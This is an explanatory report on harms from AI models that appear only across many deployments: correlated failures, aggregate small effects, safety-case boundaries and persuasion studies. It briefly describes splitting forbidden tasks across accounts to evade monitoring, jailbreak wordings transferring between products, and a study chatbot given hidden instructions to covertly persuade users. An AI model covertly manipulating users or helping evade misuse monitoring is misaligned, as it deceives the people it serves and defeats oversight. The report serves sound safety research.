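# Population-level risk from AI models: harms that appear only across many deployments, and who can assess them

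## The harms, the actors and what each can see

One company trains a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and thousands of others build it into their own products. Population-level risk, or aggregate risk, is the risk of a harm that appears only in the total across many users or many of those products. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people. Safety checks rarely cover these combined effects. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) surveyed audits of language models and found that most examine either the model by itself or one finished application.

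In a hypothetical case, 5,000 companies run products on the same model, such as pharmacy apps, insurers' help desks and staff benefits portals. In each product, 2,000 users a year describe a symptom that a doctor ought to look at, and 300 of them would put off the appointment whatever they read. The model's answers lean very slightly towards reassurance, which leads two more to delay. When each company does its yearly review, the reviewers read a sample of answers and find nothing wrong, because no single answer is wrong. They also count the users who delayed and get roughly 300, but chance alone moves that number by about 16 either way, so they cannot detect the two extra cases. Every product passes its review, although across all 5,000 the model's answers cause 10,000 people a year to see a doctor later than they should.

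An analyst with all 5,000 counts would be better placed. The expected number of delays is 1.5 million, and chance moves it by only about 1,100, so an excess of 10,000 would be too large to attribute to chance. But the analyst would still need to know that the natural rate of delay is 15.0 per cent and not 15.1. Establishing that would require a comparison with similar people who did not use the model, because more counts of the same users cannot reveal the natural rate.

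Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call the reviewers' mistake "trajectory neglect", which means inferring that a system must be safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable answer in the sample. They give three reasons why harm that builds up is hard to catch: no single event draws attention to it, the circumstances people bring to the conversation make cause hard to assign, and an assessor has to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period before measuring anything. Their position paper reasons from research on social media. It offers mechanisms to look for but does not show that AI products are already doing such harm.

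### Three forms of harm

Population-level harm takes three forms. In one, small effects add up across many people, as with the late appointments, where each answer does little or nothing to most people who read it.

Failures can also share a cause. When many products run on the same model, a fault in that model can appear in all of them at the same time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how a fault in a model shared by many software agents reaches all of them at once, whereas faults in separate models stay local and average out as the number of agents grows.

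Finally, someone can spread misuse across different accounts or products by splitting a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. No single service then receives enough of the requests to recognise the task.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the harmful intentions behind misuse often become clear only when someone views several interactions together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives much the same reason in *Covered Models* for storing 30 days of traffic to its most capable systems. Both companies were explaining data policies that some customers dislike, and neither page describes an actual case, so these statements about what monitoring needs are weak evidence of how often such misuse happens.

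A single organisation can assess the whole risk when a harm occurs inside one deployment, however severe the harm. If a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take a lethal dose, for example, the hospital has the conversation, the patient's record and the power to switch the chatbot off. The distinction between harm in one deployment and harm across many also matters to insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price the linked losses that would follow a failure at an AI supplier.

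Some harms sit on the border. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A reader could recognise each of those conversations alone. The rate is another thing: a company with a few hundred conversations would probably see none and might conclude that there were none to see. (Sharma and colleagues measured potential in the text of conversations, which is some way short of measuring harm to the people who had them.)

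### Who holds what

When someone types a question into the hypothetical pharmacy app, the app's builder adds instructions and filters, and a cloud company may then send the question to its own copy of the model. The answer returns by the same route. One organisation often fills more than one of these roles.

| Actor | Part in the chain | What it normally holds | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
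| Model provider | Trains the model and offers it to others | Traffic through its own service, for as long as it stores it; details of paying accounts | Traffic on resellers' clouds; what users did next |
| Cloud reseller | Runs a copy of the model for its own customers | Traffic to that copy, where it stores any; customer accounts | Traffic elsewhere; what users did next |
| Application builder | Builds a product around the model | Its own instructions, filters and test results | Knowledge of the model's training; other firms' products |
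| Deployer | Runs the product | User accounts, logs, complaints, sometimes outcomes | Anything about other deployers' users |
| User | Asks, and acts on the answer | Their own conversations and what came of them | Everyone else's |
| Regulator | Enforces the rules | Documents and incident reports that firms must supply | Day-to-day usage data |

"Deployer" in the table means an organisation that runs a product or service built on someone else's model. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the word more narrowly. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that the Act's deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional capacity, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool. The Act treats a firm that embeds a model in a product as the "provider" of an AI system.

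How much data a model provider holds depends on how the customer accesses the model and on the contract. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when a business connects its software directly to Anthropic's service, Anthropic does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models, where it keeps them for 30 days. Some customers also have zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs after answering, except to meet legal duties or when automated safety systems flag a conversation.

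When a cloud company resells a model, the model's developer may not see how customers use it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers other companies' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies a model provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider cannot see logs, prompts or answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic for two of the Claude models for up to 30 days and does not pass it on. Microsoft likewise does not give OpenAI the prompts and answers of customers who use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

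A provider may be unable to tell one end user from another, even on its own service. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers include a scrambled identifier for each user but does not require it. The pharmacy app handles only a small share of the traffic, but its operator may well know whether a customer came back with a prescription.

Neumann and Singh argue that each actor in the chain behind a single product typically sees and controls only the part it manages, so nobody observes all the components together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests why actors don't learn about risks that arise elsewhere in the chain. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. They may also not know that they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's.

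Anyone assessing population-level harm must also look across products, and even the list of products is incomplete. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and identified about 9,700 organisations. Private deals do not appear in such documents, and coverage is densest around the large model providers and thinner further down the chain, where most users are.

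### Safety cases and their boundaries

Other industries usually show that a danger is under control with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and aerospace, carmaking and healthcare adopted it later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough"; in one of the paper's examples, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under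 which the case holds. Everyone treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer tests it, and a board or regulator decides whether to accept it.

A safety case has a duty holder, the person or organisation with the legal or contractual responsibility for showing that a given risk is under control. For a nuclear plant, this is the company seeking the licence, because the regulator must approve a safety case before granting one. An AI supply chain has no obvious duty holder. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes that each task should fall to whoever has enough information or capability to act on it, or substantially more than others in the chain. That is sensible for most risks, but responsibility for the late appointments could fall to either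 the model provider, which can see across many deployments, or the pharmacies, which have the outcomes.

Every safety case also has a system boundary, which separates what the case covers from what it assumes. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask for separate lists of what lies inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope. They drafted a case for an invented robot maker, RobotCorp, that wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write code for its machines. Inside the boundary are the model as RobotCorp has configured it, the model's permissions, the monitoring of the code it writes and the means of updating robots if harmful code gets through. The model as Google supplies it is part of the environment, so RobotCorp vouches only for its own deployment.

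That is a reasonable place to draw the line, because RobotCorp cannot inspect how Google trained Gemini. It also means that no claim in RobotCorp's case would change if a thousand other robot makers used the same model, with the same flaw. Barrett and colleagues found that AI developers do not fill this gap by giving customers a safety case for the model as a component, which suppliers in other safety-critical industries provide for their components. They had to work from a safety case published by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the published case did not specify whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

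Safety cases can each be sound while their combined risk is unacceptable. RobotCorp's draft sets a target of 1 in 10,000. Suppose this is the chance of unacceptable harm during the three months the claim covers, and that 5,000 firms each meet it independently. The chance that at least one of them causes such harm is then about 39 per cent per quarter. Every firm has still kept its promise, because none of them promised anything about the combined risk. Similarly, each pharmacy app can truthfully report two extra delays among 2,000 users. In both examples, many firms contribute to a total harm that may have no duty holder.

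In principle, a safety case could have a wider boundary. Buhl and colleagues allow its setting to be general release, with many people free to use the model as they like. They mention in a footnote that such cases may need arguments about "the diffuse effects of widespread use", but they don't develop any because developers' own safety policies concentrate on dangerous capabilities. The safety engineers' definition that Feakins and colleagues quote is narrower. It refers to "a given application in a given operating environment", which hardly describes general release.

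Who, if anyone, can assess population-level risk, and is the model provider's view of total usage the only possible basis for arguing that the risk is acceptably low? The provider is the natural candidate, since no pharmacy app will ever hold the other 4,999 counts. But the provider would see conversations, and the harm is in missed appointments. It also wouldn't see usage through a reseller such as AWS or under zero data retention. If the model were open-weight (free for anyone to download and run without contact with its developer), the provider wouldn't see the traffic of copies that other people run.

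## Failures that hit many applications at the same time

Products that run on one model can fail together for several reasons. The model may make an error, such as treating a dangerous combination of medicines as harmless, and then every pharmacy app built on it gives the same bad advice. If someone finds a wording that makes one product ignore its safety rules, the same wording may well work on others. A faulty update from the provider can change thousands of products overnight, even though their operators did nothing, and an outage at the provider can stop them all.

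Users report an outage within minutes, but a shared blind spot can go unnoticed for years because the apps all give the same answer and none looks odd next to the rest.

Safety engineers named such failures long before language models existed. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that in a common mode failure, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. In a common cause failure, one event, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, disables several systems almost at once. They also caution that if two companies customise the same model, by training it further on their own examples or connecting it to their own documents, both may still inherit its limitations. Even separate models will probably have similar limitations if their developers trained them on the same data.

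### How correlation changes the total

Suppose that n applications use a model and that each has a probability p of failing on any given day. The correlation between the failures of any two applications is ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If X is the number of applications that fail on a given day, its variance is:

Var(X) = n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

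Each of the n applications contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the n − 1 other applications. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how much the number of failures typically differs from its average. The formula assumes the same p for every application and the same ρ for every pair.

With 10,000 applications and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the average is 100 failures a day whatever the correlation. The spread is another matter:

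| Correlation ρ | Expected number failing | Standard deviation | Days in 10,000 on which two given applications both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 | 11 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 | 100 |

If failures were uncorrelated, nearly every day would have between 70 and 130 of them. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is three times the average, so most days must be better than average and a few must be far worse. Even with a million applications, the share that fails each day would still vary by about 3 percentage points.

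Even ρ doesn't determine how many applications fail on the worst day. At ρ = 0.1, about 1,090 applications might fail together roughly one day in eleven, with no failures on other days. With the same p and ρ, about 90 might instead fail on an ordinary day and all 10,000 roughly once in a thousand days.

A deployer cannot estimate ρ from its own records, however long and complete they are. From them it can establish that its application fails on 1 per cent of days (p), but that rate is the same whether or not the other 9,999 applications fail on the same days. To estimate ρ, someone has to compare records from at least two applications for the same days, using the same definition of failure.

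The earlier figure of 39 per cent, for the chance that at least one of 5,000 firms causes unacceptable harm in a quarter, also depends on the firms failing independently. If they always fail together, the chance drops to 1 in 10,000, but any failure then means that all 5,000 cause such harm at once.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* makes model developers responsible for checking whether correlated failures across high-stakes uses could cause severe harm. When the failure is wrong advice, though, developers may need deployers' records to find out which products failed and when.

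### People whom every system fails

Much of the research on shared algorithms is about hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and ask whether this can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does best by using it, yet the two firms would hire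 better people in total if both used humans. This happens because the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas an independent ranking might have found a good candidate whom the algorithm missed.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. It was about 4 per cent in one example with three candidates and about 0.2 per cent in another with three firms. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the firms are better off sharing it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

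Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person*. This happens when the same individuals get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two employers each reject 20 per cent of applicants, for instance, about 4 per cent should get two rejections by chance. If 8 per cent do, the measure is 2.

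They tested whether sharing training data raises this number. Using German credit records and US census data, they trained models for related predictions, such as whether a person has a job and whether the same person has health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same people's records, and others from different people in the same dataset. Sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong. Error rates were nearly identical, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

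The results for sharing a model were more mixed. On photographs, models that started from a shared model (OpenAI's CLIP) failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, contrary to the researchers' expectations. On text, results were most homogeneous when the researchers left the shared model unaltered and added only a simple classifier on top. So ρ depends partly on how each company adapts the model, and cannot be determined just from a list of which companies use which models.

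In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later studied 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and the algorithms recommend whom to consider. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any of them. The algorithms turned down about 42 per cent of all applications. At that rate, if the decisions were independent, only about one in 6,000 of these people would be turned down all ten times. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed figure.

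In an earlier experiment used for comparison, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets cover different jobs and countries, so the shared vendor may not explain the whole difference between them. Pymetrics also reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so some of the correlation comes from judging the same data again, though this makes little difference to the applicant.

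### Whether a second provider removes the correlation

Replacing one shared model with several different ones may not stop applications from failing on the same inputs. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured shared failures among commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates between 22 and 47 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9 per cent.

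Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

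That 60 per cent measures how often models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not a value of ρ, which describes how often they are wrong together. Kim and colleagues addressed the practical question more directly by simulating 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 use one model, 75 per cent of applicants get no interviews. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20 per cent got none. If the firms' rankings were random and independent, 0.3 per cent would get none. Using different models therefore removed most of the shared rejection but left far more than independent rankings would, although some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuited to the job.

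Newer studies also find that a mixture of models helps less than one might hope:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When several got a question wrong, 87 per cent of them on average chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while for human forecasters 0.1 to 0.3 is typical.
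- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on code written by twelve models. A majority vote among five of them gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

This problem may get worse as models become more capable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Nobody has yet shown this in real markets.

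There are reasons to discount some of these numbers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same wrong answer, but six of those questions had either a wrong answer key or more than one right answer. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on how often one expects independent models to agree, and on which models and questions one includes. If a question is hard for every model, they will fail on it together even if they have nothing else in common. The cause of a shared failure matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the size of the harm, since people get the same wrong answer on the same day whatever the cause.

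A second provider should still help a good deal with outages and faulty updates, as long as the two providers don't depend on the same cloud company. Financial supervisors have the same worry about banks that share AI suppliers. A second provider helps least with blind spots, which are also the failures that nobody notices.

The researchers didn't need providers' usage data for these comparisons. They gave several models the same questions, or used public results from people who had. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends that auditors compare models' behaviour directly in this way, because company names and model designs are weak guides to whether failures will coincide. Outsiders can therefore estimate part of the correlation, but only for the questions they think to ask.

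### Deployments that get in each other's way

Harm can also arise when no application fails by itself. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents, models that carry out tasks for a user, in four simulated settings where several people need the same limited resource. It compared a team, in which each person has a separate agent and the agents can message each other, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. The study used 77 scenarios and up to five models per setting, with tasks chosen so that a current model could manage them for one user.

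In one setting, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result and the team 30 per cent. With the smaller Sonnet 5, the coordinator achieved 32 per cent and the team 12 per cent. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

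The other settings were a queue for merging software changes, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all of them, but by varying amounts. In the software queue, Opus 5 teams reached 81 per cent of the best result and the coordinator reached 92. In the clinic, when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams handled 70 per cent of urgent cases properly and the coordinator handled 85. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap shrank to four points or less for three of the five models. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it often committed to the order before the message reached its working context.

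Some of these failures were easy to repair. Three extra instructions to every clinic agent raised the Opus 5 teams from about 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues added a software check that stops an agent from ordering until it has read its messages, then reran the failed attempts. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these reruns succeeded, although 46 per cent succeeded when rerun without the check. The repairs need somebody with authority over all the agents, or at least over the booking system, and there may be no such person when the agents belong to different companies.

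The correlation formula doesn't capture this kind of harm, because it counts failures of separate applications. A safety case for any one of these agents could easily miss it too.

*Worse Together* compares many agents with one, so it doesn't show that the agents did badly because they shared a model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of sameness. Agents in groups of nine had to divide their requests between shared resources, and a group could complete at most eight jobs. In one arrangement all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, and in another each saw a different one. Both arrangements used the same set of instructions overall, distributed differently among the groups. Although agents running on the model Sol sent almost the same number of requests to the main resource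 either way (160 and 158 out of 216), groups with a common number completed 5.1 jobs on average, and groups with different numbers completed 7.3. With another model, Haiku, the numbers in the instructions made no difference, because every agent always chose the same resource.

### When sharing a model is still safer

Sharing an algorithm can do little overall harm, and even have advantages, when it allocates something scarce, such as jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers share an algorithm or not. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Kim and colleagues found a benefit for applicants in their simulated market. When all firms used one model, the same candidates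 received several offers and could choose among them, so the people who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred. Medical advice isn't scarce in this way. One patient's good advice doesn't use up anyone else's, so a blind spot shared by every pharmacy app adds to the number of people harmed.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove when a single algorithm makes the decisions. The pymetrics research partly supports this, since one vendor's records let outsiders check hundreds of positions at once. But the outsiders had to examine each position separately to find the adverse impact. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, which passes the usual US test for adverse impact. About 11 per cent of the positions failed that test for Black applicants, which a provider would have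 missed if it looked only at its own totals.

A shared model may also fail less often than the independent models it replaces. Suppose that 10,000 companies can choose between independent models that fail 1 per cent of the time and one shared model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, with a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between failures at different companies. The shared model halves the expected number of failures, from 100 a day to 50. If each failure causes separate harm, as a wrong answer about a tax form does, the shared model is the better choice and the correlation hardly matters.

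The timing of failures matters when the failed applications rely on the same backup. If human staff can take over from 200 failed applications a day, they would practically never run out of capacity with the independent models. With the shared model, about 1,045 applications might fail together on one day in 21, overwhelming the staff about 17 times a year. The shared model would be safer in this case only if its bursts of failures were much rarer, or small enough for the staff to handle.

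A better model may not help the people who most need it to improve, those whom every competing model also fails. Toups and colleagues looked at commercial systems that had become more accurate from one year to the next. Errors that every competing system also made were 27 per cent of those a system could have fixed, but only 10 per cent of those it did fix.

A provider can fix a fault for everyone at once, but how much this helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault and whether the harm is tolerable until then. A provider can withdraw a faulty update within hours, if deployers accept the correction and haven't pinned their products to an older version. A blind spot in medical advice may be just as quick to fix once found, but by then people may have acted on the advice for years. The provider is also poorly placed to judge how much simultaneous failure is tolerable, because that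 depends on how many pharmacists, clerks or doctors are available to take over.

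## Small effects on each user, multiplied across millions

The late appointments in the pharmacy example add up from two extra cases a year at each of 5,000 apps, so they would do harm even if no two apps ever failed on the same day.

Public health researchers have long dealt with harm that builds up in this way. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. For example, in his figures a mother over 45 was about 50 times as likely as a mother under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. But women under 30 had 78 per cent of all babies and 51 per cent of those with Down's syndrome, compared with 13 per cent of those with Down's syndrome for women of 40 and over.

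Model providers that count rare, severe conversations could find every one and still miss most of the harm, if most of it comes from slight effects on ordinary users.

Rose also described a "prevention paradox": a measure that does a population a lot of good may offer very little to each person who takes part. If the provider corrected the model's reassuring tone, 10,000 more people a year would see a doctor on time. No single pharmacy would notice the difference, so none has much reason to ask for the correction.

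### How large a trial has to be

Suppose a model's answers raise the share of people who choose "yes" in a yes/no decision from 50.0 to 50.1 per cent. One person in a thousand then decides differently, which amounts to 50,000 decisions among 50 million users.

The most reliable way to detect such a shift is a randomised trial, in which chance determines who uses the model and who doesn't. The number of people needed in each of the two groups, or arms, is roughly:

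n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who choose "yes" in each arm. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift (its "power"). The first bracket squared is then about 7.85, and the second bracket is about 0.5 when both shares are near 50 per cent. Dividing their product by 0.001² gives 3.9 million people in each arm.

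Because the formula squares the difference, a shift one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people to detect:

| People in each arm | Smallest shift detected with 80% power | Decisions that shift would change among 50 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 3.1 million |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 310,000 |
| 1 million | 0.2 points | 100,000 |
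| 3.9 million | 0.1 points | 50,000 |

A trial with 10,000 people in each arm is large by the standards of social science, but it could easily miss an effect that changes several hundred thousand decisions. An effect is a little easier to detect among the pharmacy apps' users, because only 15 per cent of them delay and a share further from 50 per cent varies less. Detecting a rise from 15.0 to 15.1 per cent still takes about 2 million people in each arm, or two-fifths of all the apps' users.

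Researchers need fewer people in a trial if they know something about each person beforehand. If people's earlier opinions account for 80 per cent of the variation in their later ones, the trial needs only a fifth as many people. This helps much more with political opinions, which researchers can ask about before and after the trial, than with one-off decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about a new symptom.

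Large online platforms can run trials on the necessary scale. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment conducted with Facebook during the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who said they had voted, while about 600,000 randomly chosen users saw no reminder. The researchers checked public voting records for roughly a tenth of the users and found that the reminder had raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. It again found a significant increase, although such messages usually have less effect in elections where voters already hear from many campaigns.

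Even this experiment was too small to detect a shift of 0.1 points, because the smaller group limits the precision. With 600,000 people in that group, a trial can reliably detect a shift of about 0.18 points, or 0.57 if voting records are available for only a tenth of them. To detect 0.1 points, Facebook would have had to withhold the reminder from about 2 million people, and the researchers would have needed voting records for all of them.

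### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Political persuasion is the most thoroughly tested way in which chatbots might shift a population, and the effects in experiments are large. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100 twice, and in between most of them talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, the average set-up moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, and the researchers estimated 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, though the most persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent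 of the effect remained a month later.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 participants to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, as the think tank AEI recounts in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbots' effects in Canada and Poland were larger still. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

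Experiments in 2026 confirmed that chatbots persuade well, and tracked participants for longer than earlier experiments had. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set models against elite debaters, including four world champions, and the models were more persuasive by 4.6 points. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

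A change of opinion does not necessarily lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after talking to a model. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, so tracking only users' opinions would be a poor guide to what they went on to do.

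These experiments measure the effect of discussing politics with a chatbot, and the researchers generally paid people to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered US voters, who used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

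The table gives each result in standard deviations of people's answers and as support for a hypothetical ballot proposal. The last column simply multiplies the change in support by 50 million people.

| | Change in opinion | Change in support (95% interval) | Multiplied by 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 500,000 people |
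| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) | 10.5 million people |

Scaling up the result from the open conversation would therefore overstate the effect of the hidden persuasion about twentyfold. The interval for hidden persuasion is also wide. It includes both no change and a shift of 3.7 points, which would be 1.85 million people. The opinion scale gave a more precise result, most likely because the researchers could adjust for people's earlier opinions. Without that adjustment, groups of this size would give a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect itself. The actual standard error was 0.018.

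### Loneliness

Any loneliness caused by a chatbot would build up over months, and a conversation that makes someone slightly lonelier may look pleasant. In a joint study, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). People who spent more time on it each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot.

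This doesn't establish that the extra time made them lonely. The researchers randomised whether people typed or spoke and what kind of topics they discussed, but people decided how long to talk. The analysis accounted for how lonely they were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have increased both loneliness and time with the chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the fall could be due to holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

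*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a better comparison. The study had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks and another 1,506 have one conversation. The researchers also adjusted the model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, but the relationship-seeking versions did make people more attached. Users' sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the relationship-avoiding versions.

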